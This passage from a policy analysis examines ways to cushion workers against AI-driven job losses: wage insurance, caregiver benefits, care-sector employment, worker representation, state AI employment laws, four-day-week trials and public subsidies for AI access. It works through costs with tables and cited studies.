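In 2001 Litan and the economist Lori Kletzer proposed paying half of a displaced worker's wage gap, up to $10,000 a year, for two years from the date of the layoff. A bookkeeper who found the $45,000 job after six months would receive $7,500 a year for the remaining 18 months, or $11,250. Because the two years start at the layoff, workers lose a month of benefits for each month they spend searching. This gives them a reason to return to work quickly, but it penalizes those who live where jobs are scarce.

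Wage insurance like this is affordable in ordinary times. From 2021 through 2023, 2.6 million people lost a job they had held for at least three years, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, or roughly 870,000 a year. About two-thirds had found new work by January 2024. If 40 percent of those with new jobs took a pay cut and each drew $10,000, the cost would be about $2.3 billion for each year's layoffs. Raising the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment insurance to 50 percent would cost about 20 times as much.

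### Brief or lasting job losses

Marinescu argues that the right mix of support depends on whether AI causes a temporary rise in unemployment or a lasting shortage of jobs. If the rise is temporary, support should insure people's income while encouraging them to move to growing industries. If the shortage lasts, support should guarantee an income and put less emphasis on getting people into work.

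She proposes two programs to cover both cases. AI Adjustment Insurance would give workers displaced by AI longer unemployment benefits, retraining and wage insurance. A Digital Dividend would pay everyone a small amount of cash, which Congress could increase if jobs became permanently scarce.

The example of the 800,000 displaced workers shows why one policy can't serve both purposes. Suppose everyone who finds new work receives $10,000 in wage insurance, and everyone else receives $1,000 a month for a year.

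| | 60% find new work | 20% find new work |
|---|---|---|
| Wage insurance | $4.8 billion | $1.6 billion |
| Cash for those without work | $3.8 billion | $7.7 billion |
| Total | $8.6 billion | $9.3 billion |

Spending on wage insurance falls by two-thirds when the crisis gets worse, because fewer people qualify. A government that offered only wage insurance could therefore spend less than it had budgeted during a period of severe job losses.

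Training has a similar weakness, because when there are too few jobs, a course may only help one person get a job that would otherwise have gone to another. In *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?*, Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found something similar in a French trial of help for young, educated job seekers. Part of the gain came from jobs that people who got no help would otherwise have taken, especially where the labor market was weak.

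Marinescu's approach is difficult to use because nobody will know at first which case applies. In *Economic Policy for AGI*, Jacobs and Imas (2026) assess eleven policies partly by how durable they would be across scenarios. (AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people.) A small Digital Dividend passes that test because the payment system would exist before a crisis. But even $50 a month for every adult would cost about $162 billion a year, and the money would have to come from a new tax. Congress could instead build the system and test it on a limited group.

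Congress could offer Marinescu's insurance to all displaced workers, not only those displaced by AI, so that nobody has to prove what caused each layoff. The government could then use these workers' re-employment rate to decide when to shift money from wage insurance and training to cash.

The government could also respond to lasting job losses by creating jobs. Edwards (2026) suggests letting people opt into public employment instead of taking unemployment benefits, starting with a revived and larger AmeriCorps, the national service program. This would give people work experience as well as money, but it would need useful tasks and supervisors ready at short notice. Edwards considers health insurance a bigger obstacle to any long-term program than the government's ability to run one.

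### Paying people who care for relatives

OpenAI does not say how much its "direct support" for people who look after relatives would pay, or how much care someone must provide to qualify. One summary of the full paper calls this support a "family benefit".

No realistic benefit could pay for all unpaid care, given the value estimated in the National Partnership for Women & Families' *Americans' Unpaid Caregiving Is Worth More Than $1 Trillion Each Year*. Paying 10 million caregivers $500 a month would cost $60 billion a year. The National Partnership instead supports paid leave under a federal bill, the FAMILY Act, which would give a typical worker more than $9,700 over 12 weeks. That is about $810 a week, much more than $500 a month, but it is meant for a short absence from work, not years of caring for a parent with dementia.

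Germany pays people who need care at home between €347 and €990 a month, depending on how much help they need, and recipients can pass the money on to a relative. Britain pays caregivers directly, but those who earn even a pound over the weekly limit lose the entire allowance, and the government has demanded repayment from tens of thousands of people who went over it. An American benefit should avoid this sudden loss by shrinking gradually as earnings rise, particularly if OpenAI wants displaced workers to combine care with part-time work.

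Cash for caregivers could also make it easier for them to leave the workforce permanently. Demos' *Recognizing Care as a Public Good* (2026) favors public funding for care itself. Roughly half of working caregivers say caring disrupts their jobs, and Demos expects that publicly funded care would help them stay in work. This would suit a bookkeeper who is still employed and has a sick parent, but cash is probably more useful to one who has already lost the job.

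### Care work as a destination

OpenAI also hopes displaced workers will move into childcare, eldercare, education, health care and community services, which it calls the "care and connection economy" (quoted in TechRadar's *OpenAI says AI could mean a 4-day week*). The paper makes this conditional on investment in training, wages and job quality. The condition matters because the jobs that are easiest to enter pay the least. These are the Bureau of Labor Statistics' figures for May 2024.

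| Job | Median annual pay | Share of $60,000 | Usual preparation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Childcare worker | $32,050 | 53% | Short training |
| Home health or personal care aide | $34,900 | 58% | Short training |
| Nursing assistant | $39,530 | 66% | A state-approved course |
| Elementary school teacher | $62,310 | 104% | A degree and a license |
| Licensed practical nurse | $62,340 | 104% | About a year of study and a license |
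| Registered nurse | $93,600 | 156% | Two to four years of study and a license |

The number of vacancies overstates how many people the sector could absorb. The Bureau projects about 766,000 openings a year for home health and personal care aides between 2024 and 2034, nearly enough for all 800,000 displaced workers. But it projects that the number of these jobs will grow by only about 74,000 a year. The other openings arise because aides leave, often for better pay elsewhere. If displaced workers filled them and left just as quickly, the vacancies would soon return.

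Eldercare employs the equivalent of about 4.5 million full-time workers, according to the Progressive Policy Institute. It would have to grow by 18 percent to take in all 800,000 workers displaced from just one occupation in one year. Education has less room because falling birth rates mean fewer pupils, and the Bureau expects the number of elementary school teachers to shrink slightly.

Most of the growth would need public money. Medicaid pays for the majority of home care, and federal law lets states treat much of that care as optional, so it is easy to cut when budgets are tight. Congress's 2025 Medicaid cuts therefore work against OpenAI's idea. The essay *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* also warns of fraud, noting that personal care providers account for more criminal convictions than any other type of provider. Rapid expansion would make fraud harder to control.

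The same essay goes too far in objecting that the plan creates a "closed loop" in which government money pays displaced workers to care for people, with no "real economy" behind it. Looking after a child or an old person is a real service whoever pays for it, just as teaching in a public school is. The Century Foundation's *The Care Imperative* argues that spending on care also raises economic output and employment, partly by letting other people work. The plan is still vulnerable, because the wages depend on legislators continuing to vote for them.

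Some displaced workers will not want these jobs. Men have been slow to enter care work, even after factory closures. That may matter less for workers displaced by AI, since more than four in five American bookkeeping clerks are women. Displaced workers would also rarely need to move, because care jobs exist wherever there are children and old people. This could help workers in declining areas, for whom Meyers and Besanko call geography "a stubborn anchor."

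People may also overlook jobs outside their old field. In *Providing Advice to Jobseekers at Low Cost* (2019), Michèle Belot and colleagues tested an online tool in Edinburgh that suggested related occupations. Users broadened their search and got 44 percent more interviews. But such advice can't make a bookkeeper willing to accept a pay cut of more than 40 percent.

### Whether care jobs pay enough

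The care jobs that a bookkeeper could start next month pay too little to replace office work. A home aide earning $34,900 a year would make $69,800 over two years. The old wage insurance rules would add $10,000, for a total of $79,800, compared with $120,000 in the bookkeeper's previous job.

A licensed practical nurse earns slightly more than the bookkeeper did, and a registered nurse earns much more. Reaching those jobs takes one to four years, so workers would need an income as well as training money. Two years at $450 a week would cost $46,800, plus perhaps $8,000 for community college. At that price, training 50,000 people would cost about $2.7 billion. Nursing schools already turn away tens of thousands of qualified applications a year because they lack teachers and hospital placements, so Congress would need to expand the schools before offering vouchers for nursing training. Some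 displaced workers would be unable to do the job or too close to retirement for the training to pay off.

Jobs as aides are much more numerous, and the remedy for them is higher pay. Because public programs are the main customer, the government can raise wages by paying providers more and requiring them to pass the money on. An extra $5 an hour for 4.5 million full-time workers would cost about $47 billion a year before payroll taxes. A home aide would then earn about $45,300, close to the pay of the $45,000 office job in the wage insurance example but still a quarter less than the bookkeeper used to earn.

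## Giving workers a say and a share when employers adopt AI

OpenAI's two workplace ideas, worker voice and efficiency dividends, apply while an employer is still deciding how to use AI and what to do with the savings. Safety nets and retraining reach people later, after they have lost work.

The worker voice proposal would give employees "a formal way to collaborate with management." The Decoder reports that they would help choose where to introduce AI first, such as in dangerous, repetitive or physically demanding tasks, and that AI should not add to their workload, limit their autonomy or undercut fair pay. Under the efficiency dividends proposal, employers whose costs fall would contribute more to retirement, health care and family care. Employers and unions would also try a 32-hour week at full pay. If output and service held steady, the freed hours would become a permanently shorter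 week, paid time off that workers could save for later, or both, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Proposes Four-Day Workweek To Harness AI Productivity Gains*.

Almost none of these proposals would bind employers. OpenAI wants someone, presumably the government, to "incentivize" the shorter-week trials, but it doesn't say how. The larger benefit contributions depend on employers' goodwill. Limits on harmful uses of AI would need a law or a contract to enforce them, and OpenAI specifies neither. A "formal" role for workers could mean anything from a quarterly meeting to a veto. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* points out that OpenAI's paper never mentions collective bargaining, which is how American workers have usually won such a role.

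### How much power each arrangement gives workers

Suppose the firm that employs the $60,000 bookkeeper wants an AI system to process invoices and track how quickly each clerk corrects its mistakes. The clerks' options for responding vary a great deal.

| Arrangement | What the employer must do | Can staff change or stop the system? |
|---|---|---|
| Consultation | Inform staff and hear their views | Only if management agrees |
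| Collective bargaining (United States) | Negotiate over pay, hours and working conditions | Yes, if the contract allows it or a strike succeeds |
| Works council (Germany) | Get the council's consent to technology that can monitor staff | Yes, until the two sides agree or a panel rules |
| Law on automated management (California) | Involve a human in firing and discipline | No, but the state can penalize violations |

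Consulting workers costs employers little and can improve an AI system. Clerks who process invoices, for example, know which ones the system mishandles. Data & Society's *Last Place in the AI-First Economy* (2026) argues that including workers' perspectives achieves less without an assurance that workers will benefit.

American law makes it awkward for employers to consult workers who have no union. To stop companies from setting up sham unions, the National Labor Relations Act of 1935 forbids employers to create or dominate an organization that deals with management over pay, hours or working conditions. In 1992 the National Labor Relations Board applied this rule to employee committees at Electromation, an Indiana manufacturer. A standing staff committee that negotiated over AI and workloads could also break it. About 94 percent of private-sector workers have no union, so OpenAI's proposal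 could give most of them a formal role only if many more workers unionized or Congress changed the law.

A union can force management to negotiate, though not always over the decision to buy an AI system. Many contracts leave technology choices to management, so the union can bargain only over the effects, such as layoffs and retraining. The Economic Policy Institute's *Strengthening collective bargaining to protect workers from AI* argues that workers need this kind of bargaining power as employers deploy AI.

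German employees can elect a works council, a body separate from the union, in any workplace with at least five permanent staff. The employer needs the council's consent to introduce technology that can monitor behavior or performance. German courts interpret this category broadly enough to include most office software. If the two sides can't agree, a panel decides, with equal numbers from each side and a neutral chair. Since 2021, a council assessing AI has had the right to bring in an outside expert at the employer's expense.

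The council's veto concerns surveillance more than jobs. In January 2024 a Hamburg labor court refused to let a works council block the use of ChatGPT at a manufacturer, where employees used it through their own accounts, so the employer couldn't see what they typed. A council also couldn't stop the bookkeeper's firm from deciding it needed fewer clerks, but it could insist on severance pay if the layoff were large enough. A common German formula is half a month's salary per year of service, or $25,000 for a bookkeeper with ten years at the firm.

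### What German worker representation has achieved

Works councils seem to influence where employers adopt technology as well as slow its adoption. Sabrina Genz, Lutz Bellmann and Britta Matthes (2019), in *Do German Works Councils Counter or Foster the Implementation of Digital Technologies?*, found that workplaces with a council had less digital equipment overall. Where many employees did physically demanding work, however, councils seemed to encourage its adoption. This is close to the priorities OpenAI hopes workers would set. The study compares workplaces that differ in other ways too, and it predates generative AI.

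The best causal evidence concerns workers' seats on company boards. Germany used to require all stock corporations, apart from some family firms, to give workers a third of the seats on the supervisory board, which oversees management. In August 1994 it dropped this rule for new corporations with fewer than 500 employees but kept it for existing ones. *Labor in the Boardroom* (Simon Jäger, Benjamin Schoefer and Jörg Heining, 2021) compares companies founded shortly before and after the change. Those with worker directors invested more and outsourced less, but they did not pay higher wages or share more of their profits with staff.

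This complicates OpenAI's pairing of the two ideas, because it suggests that giving workers a say does not automatically give them a share. A minority of board seats lets workers influence decisions but gives them little leverage over pay.

Representation may also do more for current staff than for people hoping to be hired, who have no vote in a firm's works council. In *The Adjustment of Labor Markets to Robots* (2021), Wolfgang Dauth and colleagues studied German manufacturing from 1994 to 2014. Robots didn't raise existing workers' risk of losing their jobs, and many moved to new tasks at the same employer. The jobs that disappeared were ones that young people would otherwise have entered. The study doesn't show how much of this was due to works councils, but the pattern resembles the fall in young workers' employment in the American payroll data on AI.

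### AI clauses in American union contracts

The strongest contract clauses give workers a veto. Since 2023, actors' contracts have required studios to get a performer's consent and pay them before using AI to replicate their image, according to Bloomberg Government's *Trump's AI Plan Leaves Labor Groups Wanting More Tech Guardrails*. This protects an actor's own likeness, but for wholly synthetic performers, the 2023 film and television contract mainly required notice and a chance to bargain.

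Other contracts protect jobs. A 2026 agreement at Eastern Illinois University, reproduced by the American Federation of Teachers (AFT, 2026), rules out layoffs "as a direct result of utilizing new or existing GenAI tools." The word "direct" leaves room for dispute, since a university that cuts posts can blame falling enrollment. The Labor Heritage Foundation's *Book Workers Ratify New Contract With Artificial Intelligence Protection Clause* describes a contract with a broader promise. It covers seven people at a Washington bookshop and allows AI to enhance their work but not replace it.

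Dockworkers on the East and Gulf coasts have much more leverage because a strike can close the ports. Their 2025 contract bars fully automated terminals and links some semi-automated equipment to extra hiring. In 2023, the Las Vegas hospitality union won severance of $2,000 per year of service for members who lose their jobs to technology. On those terms, the bookkeeper with ten years' service would get $20,000, not far below the German figure.

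An alliance of unions at the health-care company Kaiser Permanente negotiated a role for workers in decisions about AI, according to MIT Sloan's *What employers can learn from Kaiser Permanente's AI labor deal*. Such talks could catch problems like the one described by Nicolle Pillion, who answers patients' calls at Kaiser. She told Johnson (2026), in *On AI, Newsom gives labor most of what it demanded*, that her hoarse voice has caused her to struggle with software that scores her empathy.

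### State laws in late 2026

States have begun to regulate how employers use AI, mostly without giving workers any power over whether an employer adopts it.

| State | Main rule | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | No discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions | In force since 1 January 2026 |
| Connecticut | Layoff notices must disclose whether AI was involved | In force since 1 October 2026 |
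| California, SB 951 | Mass-layoff notices must include AI information if it substantially caused the job losses | Became law on 30 September 2026 |
| California, SB 947 | No firing or discipline by software alone | Starts 1 July 2027 |
| Colorado | Rules for automated systems in important decisions | Due to start 1 January 2027 |

AI Law Tracker lists the Illinois law, and Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) summarizes the two California ones. Colorado's position is less certain. The state repealed its broader 2024 AI law in May 2026, before it took effect, according to LawFuel's *Colorado's AI Act Is Dead. Long Live Colorado's AI Act* (2026). In *Colorado AI Rules Head to October Hearing Amid Lawsuit*, Mills (2026) reported in October that a lawsuit by Elon Musk's company xAI had put enforcement on hold.

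California's SB 947 is the most ambitious of these laws. Before the bill became law, Tobey, Carr and Atleson (2026) noted in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* that no other state had such a ban. An employer that relies mainly on software to fire or discipline someone must have a human corroborate the result, give the employee written notice and, on request, describe the data behind the decision. If the AI system flagged the bookkeeper as too slow, a manager would have to find supporting evidence. The manager could still fire the bookkeeper, and the firm could keep using the system.

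The civil penalty is $500 per violation. A company that used software alone to fire 100 people would owe $50,000 if each firing counted as one violation. That is less than the bookkeeper's annual salary, though other remedies could increase the total. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows that legislators weakened the bill along the way. Earlier versions let workers sue and protected "workers" against "deactivation," the term for an app cutting off a driver. The final law refers only to employees and leaves enforcement to the state's labor commissioner and public prosecutors. It also lets a union contract waive the protections.

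Freelancers may benefit more from rules under California's privacy law, which also start on 1 January 2027, according to Zweifel-Keegan (2026) in *A view from DC*. Those rules cover automated decisions about contractors as well as employees, but mostly at larger businesses.

A few California laws stop AI from taking over particular jobs. The California Federation of Labor Unions (2026) lists one that prevents the state university system from replacing its faculty with AI and another that requires public school employees to be human. Both laws limit the state's own institutions, not private firms.

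Disclosure rules are easy to pass but depend on employers answering honestly. New York added a question about automation to its layoff form in March 2025. By early 2026, roughly 160 companies had filed the form, and none had named technology as the cause. Yet employers nationwide had publicly attributed 54,694 job cuts to AI from January through November 2025, according to *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job* (Giella, 2026).

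### How much more productive a 32-hour week must be

Someone who produces 40 units in 40 hours makes one an hour. To produce 40 units in 32 hours, they must make 1.25 an hour, or 25 percent more. AI would have to save them eight hours in every 40.

Reported savings are well below that. Alexander Bick, Adam Blandin and David Deming surveyed American workers in late 2024 for *The Impact of Generative AI on Work Productivity* (2025). Those who used generative AI reported saving 5.4 percent of their hours. In a follow-up survey in August 2025, the saving across all workers, including those who didn't use it, was 1.6 percent. In OpenAI's *The State of Enterprise AI* (2025), business users of ChatGPT said it saved them 40 to 60 minutes a day. Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond measured output instead in *Generative AI at Work* (2025) and found that an AI assistant helped customer-support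 agents resolve 15 percent more problems per hour.

| Group | Hours saved in a 40-hour week | Rise in output per hour | Week with unchanged output |
|---|---|---|---|
| All American workers | 0.6 | 1.6% | 39.4 hours |
| American users of generative AI | 2.2 | 5.7% | 37.8 hours |
| Business users of ChatGPT | 3.3 to 5 | 9% to 14% | 35 to 36.7 hours |
| Customer-support agents | 5.2 | 15% | 34.8 hours |
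| Needed for a 32-hour week | 8 | 25% | 32 hours |

AI systems have improved much since these studies, so current savings are probably larger, especially in programming. But three of the four figures are self-reported by workers, and savings of a few minutes at a time don't easily add up to a full day off. Some people also spend the saved time on extra work.

AI might not help at all to shorten the week in jobs where someone has to be present. A hospital ward that needs four registered nurses on duty at all times must fill 672 hours a week. That takes 16.8 nurses working 40 hours each, or 21 working 32. At the median salary of $93,600, the extra 4.2 nurses would cost about $393,000 a year. OpenAI wants displaced workers to move into care, which is one of the hardest sectors in which to shorten the week without hiring.

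### What the four-day-week trials found

The largest study of such trials is *Work Time Reduction via a 4-Day Workweek Finds Improvements in Workers' Well-Being*, by Wen Fan and colleagues (*Nature Human Behaviour*, 2025). The researchers surveyed 2,896 employees at 141 organizations in Australia, Canada, Ireland, New Zealand, the United Kingdom and the United States before and after a six-month trial. The organizations kept pay the same and spent some weeks beforehand cutting wasted time, for example in meetings. The comparison group was 285 employees at 12 companies that did not take part.

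Burnout fell, and job satisfaction and mental and physical health improved, while the comparison group showed no such pattern. The improvements were generally largest among people whose hours fell most. Sleeping better, being less tired and feeling more able to do their jobs explained part of the improvement. About 90 percent of the organizations kept the shorter week after the trial.

But the organizations had volunteered, and a firm that sees no way to save a day a week is unlikely to sign up. Most of the organizations were small, and many did office work. Companies were not randomly assigned to the two groups. Employees also rated their own well-being, knowing that good results might help them keep the day off.

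The larger gap for OpenAI's proposal is that the study measured well-being, not output per hour. Average working time also fell by about five hours rather than eight, and offsetting that cut would take roughly 15 percent more output per hour. Most of the organizations found the time by reorganizing work, so the results can't show whether AI would free up a day elsewhere.

A few examples do involve AI. Axios' *The four-day workweek gets a new booster* (2025) reports that the head of one software startup moved it to a 32-hour week at full pay because of AI. OpenAI's trials would be more informative if they included hospitals, warehouses and call centers, and if some employers, chosen at random, started a year later than the others.

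### Who keeps the gain

Suppose AI made an accounting firm's ten bookkeepers 25 percent more productive, so that eight could do the work of ten. The firm could use the same gain in three ways. It could dismiss two bookkeepers and keep the $120,000 a year in savings for its owners, dismiss two and pass the savings on to customers through lower prices, or keep all ten on a 32-hour week at full pay.

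Competition can force even a well-meaning employer to cut jobs. If a rival dismisses two bookkeepers and lowers its prices, the firm with the four-day week may have to do the same or lose clients. Customers then get most of the gain from AI. Where a firm has few competitors, its owners can keep more of it.

Staff get a share when they are hard to replace or can act together. In *Who Profits from Patents?*, Patrick Kline and colleagues (2019) studied American firms that won valuable patents. About 30 cents of each extra dollar the patents brought in went to workers as higher earnings, but most of it went to men, higher earners and long-serving staff, whom the firms would have found hardest to replace. *No "New Deal" for OpenAI* therefore goes too far when it calls voluntary sharing of productivity gains "nonexistent" in American history. Its concern about power is still sound, because AI that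 can do a bookkeeper's job makes the bookkeeper easier to replace.

Early evidence on AI and pay supports that worry. In *Large Language Models, Small Labor Market Effects* (2025), Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard surveyed 25,000 Danish workers and linked their answers to official pay records. Users of AI chatbots saved about 3 percent of their time, and only 3 to 7 percent of that gain became higher earnings. This happened despite Denmark's strong unions, although pay agreements that last several years could delay raises.

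A firm can afford a modest efficiency dividend at today's savings. If AI saves the bookkeeper 5.4 percent of the year, that time is worth $3,240 in salary, though the firm gains this only if it puts the time to use. Half of it, $1,620, would almost cover the $1,672 an average employee pays toward single health coverage. The other half would be left to pay for the software and to share between the owners and customers.

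A 32-hour week is much harder to win. The United Auto Workers demanded one during its 2023 strike against the big Detroit carmakers and settled without it. The union's president, Shawn Fain, was still pressing for it in April 2026, according to Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026).

Bargaining across a whole industry would reduce undercutting between rival employers. The Center for American Progress' *Sectoral Bargaining Is Key to Protecting Workers During AI Transition* argues that high union membership alone is sometimes not enough when technology changes. The Roosevelt Institute's *Building Worker Power in an AI Economy* explores industry standard boards, on which representatives of workers, employers and usually the public set minimum conditions for everyone in a sector. California already has one for fast food. If every accounting firm in a state had to offer the same severance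 or shorter week, none could undercut the others by refusing, though clients could still hire firms elsewhere or use the AI system directly.

### Whether mandates slow adoption

Employers object that rules like these make AI slower and more expensive to adopt. The California Chamber of Commerce opposed both SB 947 and SB 951, citing compliance costs and potential penalties. If American firms fall behind as a result, they may have smaller gains to share.

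Some evidence supports them. In *Do Unions Affect Innovation?* (2017), Daniel Bradley, Incheol Kim and Xuan Tian compared American firms where unions narrowly won an election with firms where they narrowly lost. Three years after the election, the newly unionized firms were producing 8.7 percent fewer patents. Mandatory cuts in hours can also backfire. In *Employed 40 Hours or Not Employed 39* (2002), Bruno Crépon and Francis Kramarz estimated that 2 to 4 percent of the affected workers lost their jobs when France shortened its standard week from 40 to 39 hours in 1982.

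A 32-hour law would be a far bigger change. Senator Bernie Sanders' 2024 bill would require overtime pay after 32 hours and forbid employers to cut weekly pay. Once it took full effect, an employer that kept hourly staff at 40 hours would pay them 37.5 percent more. AI has been shown to save little time so far, so OpenAI's voluntary trials are a more sensible start than a national mandate.

The case against giving workers a say is weaker. German companies with worker directors invested more than similar companies without them, the opposite of what employers would predict. Staff are also more likely to reveal how a job could be automated if they have some assurance about what happens next.

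Delaying adoption also costs the employer fairly little. If an AI system saves $3,240 a year per bookkeeper, a 60-day review postpones about $530 of those savings. A state could require such a review and let the employer go ahead when it ends, unless staff had taken specific objections to a neutral panel. Clerks at the bookkeeper's firm might then accept the invoice system but get the speed tracking removed.

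## Providing affordable AI to everyone

OpenAI's Right to AI is meant for everyone, including freelancers, small businesses and people out of work, while works councils and union contracts help people who have an employer. OpenAI wants governments to treat AI as they once treated literacy, electricity and the internet, with affordable access and training in schools, libraries and underserved communities. According to Cabili (2026) in *OpenAI calls for robot taxes and a public wealth fund*, prices should not shut out hourly workers or community institutions.

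The Right to AI is a goal rather than a legal right, because OpenAI describes no way for someone without access to complain to a regulator or court and get a remedy. A subsidy is one possible way to provide the free or cheap baseline of AI that OpenAI wants, but OpenAI proposes no amount.

OpenAI's three comparisons would lead to quite different policies. American states spread literacy by making school compulsory and paying for it from taxes. Electricity reached most farms after the federal government began lending money to rural cooperatives in the 1930s, though farmers still paid for their power. To expand internet access, Congress has mostly subsidized private companies' networks and customers' bills. What the Right to AI costs and who controls it would largely depend on which of these models it followed.

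### Who uses AI already

Hundreds of millions of people already use AI without paying. OpenAI (2025) reported that most of ChatGPT's 800 million weekly users were on the free service, and in August 2026 OpenAI put ChatGPT's users at 1 billion.

Free access hasn't produced equal use. In early 2025 the Pew Research Center, a polling organization, found that 34 percent of American adults had ever used ChatGPT. The share was 58 percent among people under 30 and 10 percent among those 65 and over. Among people with a postgraduate degree it was 52 percent, compared with 18 percent among those who hadn't gone beyond high school. Price can't have been the main reason for these gaps, because the basic service was free. Use has grown a lot since then, and the gaps may have narrowed.

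OpenAI's 2026 figures on users' incomes are less informative. In its June 2026 policy agenda, OpenAI (2026) reported that more of its users earn under $100,000 than over. But roughly four in five American workers earn less than that, and the share worldwide is much higher. Lower earners could therefore use ChatGPT at half the rate of higher earners and still be the majority of its users.

Differences in how heavily people use AI are growing even where access is equal. OpenAI's *The Participation Economy* (2026), written for ministers of the G20 group of large economies, compares the company's business customers. In January 2026, the top tenth of firms generated 2.6 times as much AI output per user as the median firm. By June, they generated 8.3 times as much. OpenAI attributes the gap largely to training, better tools and redesigned work.

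### What quality of AI to guarantee

Free and paid ChatGPT accounts differ mainly in how much people can use the strongest models and whether they see ads. OpenAI's *AI for human agency* describes the free version as "supported by advertising." Paying customers get higher limits and more use of agents, which are AI systems that carry out a task over many steps.

OpenAI has raised its standard for adequate access to AI. In August 2025 its head of policy, Chris Lehane, wrote in Semafor that the baseline should be useful free tools. By September 2026, OpenAI wanted governments to put agents "within reach of every person" and warned that AI could entrench large institutions if no one else could afford the most capable agents.

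A guarantee of AI access designed around short chats would have looked outdated within months. In December 2025, almost no one in a sample of people using Codex, OpenAI's agent for coding and other computer work, asked it for anything that would take a person more than eight hours. By May 2026, over a quarter did. These figures cover what people requested, whether or not Codex finished it.

Congress could define the baseline as a list of tasks, such as completing an unemployment claim, explaining a lease or preparing a small firm's accounts, with a maximum error rate for each. A regulator would update the list every year. This would avoid writing one company's product into law and would cost far less than promising everyone the best model available.

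### Four ways to provide access

| Option | Cost to the public | Choice for users | Dependence on one vendor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free commercial service | None directly | Any company that offers one | Users depend on whatever terms the company sets |
| Voucher | High at retail prices | Widest | Low, if people can take their data with them |
| Bulk public purchase | Low per person | Whatever the government buys | High, especially when the contract comes up for renewal |
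| Publicly run system | High at the start | One more service beside the commercial ones | Low for AI models, though the government still has to buy chips |

Bulk buying can reduce the price sharply. In early 2025 California State University agreed to pay about $17 million over 18 months for ChatGPT for more than 460,000 students and 63,000 staff. That is less than $2 per person a month, about a tenth of the usual $20 for an individual subscription. Many of those people would barely use it, and some of the students might later become paying OpenAI customers. In autumn 2025 Estonia began a similar program, with AI tools for about 20,000 upper-secondary students and training for their teachers.

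OpenAI's *Expanding AI access and cyber defense* announced a deal in September 2026 that waives the usual license fee of $15 per user a month for federal, state, local and tribal governments and halves the price they pay for usage. An agency that rebuilds its procedures around OpenAI's agents will use them more each year and find it harder to leave, which puts it at risk when the discount ends.

Vouchers give people more choice but weaken the pressure to lower prices. If the government pays $20 a month whatever the service costs, companies have little reason to offer one for $8. Letting people keep part of what they save, or spend it on training, would help keep prices down.

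A publicly run system would give the government the most control. A 2024 California bill, SB 1047, would have created CalCompute, a public computing cluster for researchers and startups, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill. A 2025 state law revived planning for the cluster. CalCompute would supply only computing power, so the state would still have to choose a model and build a chatbot that residents wanted to use.

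### South Korea's free AI service

South Korea's AI for All program will offer all 51 million residents free AI chatbots and agents with no usage limits. The services are due to launch on December 15, according to the Korea Herald's *AI services developed under govt.-led project to launch Dec. 15* (2026), so nobody yet knows how many people will use them. The program is due to run through 2030, according to Stan's *South Korea will give all 52 million citizens free AI access* (2026).

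The government combined public computing power with private operators. It picked three of six applicant groups, led by SK Telecom, KT and Kakao, and promised them 512 of Nvidia's B200 chips in 2026, as Nam (2026) reported in *SKT, KT, Kakao consortiums selected for free AI service for public*. Residents can therefore choose among suppliers. The rules also require at least half the AI models in each service to be Korean, and at least 30 percent of usage to go to Korean models that other companies developed.

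Whether unlimited use is affordable depends on what people do with it. In *'AI for everyone' gov't initiative faces feasibility questions*, Nam (July 2026) calculated that 256 chips could serve 18.4 million people a day, assuming a medium-sized model and four questions per person, each with a 500-token answer (tokens are pieces of text usually shorter than a word). On the same assumptions, all 512 chips could serve about 37 million.

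Agents use many more tokens. If each person gave an agent one job a day that took 50,000 tokens, the same 512 chips could serve only about 1.5 million people, or 3 percent of residents. The government plans to turn the service into a personal agent for every citizen from 2027 and to help with running costs. Without much more computing power, the operators would have to slow down the "unlimited" service or switch people to weaker models.

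### What a subscription for every adult would cost

A $20 monthly subscription costs $240 a year. If 260 million of the roughly 270 million American adults signed up, the subscriptions would cost $62.4 billion a year. That is more than the $46.1 billion it would take to raise the share of unemployed people who receive unemployment insurance to 50%.

The same quality of AI should soon cost much less. The research group Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls by a factor of about 13 each year. In March 2025, OpenAI estimated a factor of about 10. At Epoch's rate, the $20 service would cost $1.54 a month after one year and 12 cents after two.

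The table shows how the annual bill would change if prices followed Epoch's estimate, if people used five times as much AI each year, or if the government always bought the newest models at $20.

| | Same capability, same use | Same capability, five times the use each year | Newest models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Now | $62.4 billion | $62.4 billion | $62.4 billion |
| After one year | $4.8 billion | $24.0 billion | $62.4 billion |
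| After two years | $0.37 billion | $9.2 billion | $62.4 billion |
| After three years | $0.03 billion | $3.6 billion | $62.4 billion |

The figures in the first column are too low for a real program, because support staff and identity checks don't become 13 times cheaper every year. If they cost $1 per person a month, they would add $3.1 billion a year. After two years, that would be more than eight times the cost of the AI itself.

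The newest models may stay expensive. Their developers have to recover what they spent on research and training. Chips are also scarce, and a business that saves thousands of dollars with a model can outbid a household for access to it. Newer systems also often get better results by doing more work on each request. For example, several agents may plan a task, check the result and try again.

So the most economical guarantee is access to AI about a year behind the best models. Congress could then pay for the newest models only where they matter most. Giving a $20 monthly subscription to the 800,000 displaced workers in the earlier example would cost $192 million a year.

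### The broadband subsidy that ran out

Congress has already subsidized one essential digital service, broadband. The Affordable Connectivity Program, which opened at the end of 2021 with $14.2 billion, gave low-income households up to $30 a month toward their bills, or up to $75 on tribal lands. They could also get $100 off a laptop or tablet. More than 23 million households joined, less than half of those eligible.

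A $30 monthly benefit for 23 million households cost $8.3 billion a year, and the program had no permanent funding. It stopped taking applications in February 2024, made its last full payments in April and ended on 1 June. Families that had signed up for faster service had to pay the full price or give it up.

It is less clear how many people the subsidy brought online. In a survey by the Federal Communications Commission, which ran the program, 68 percent of participants said they had no internet service or only inconsistent service before they joined. But Charter, a cable company with about 5 million of the subsidized households, lost only 149,000 internet customers in the quarter when the payments stopped, though it had offered discounts to keep people and some households probably cut other spending to stay connected. Still, much of the money probably helped people on tight budgets pay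 for service they already had instead of connecting new homes. An AI subsidy would be even more likely to pay for something people already had, because there are free versions of AI.

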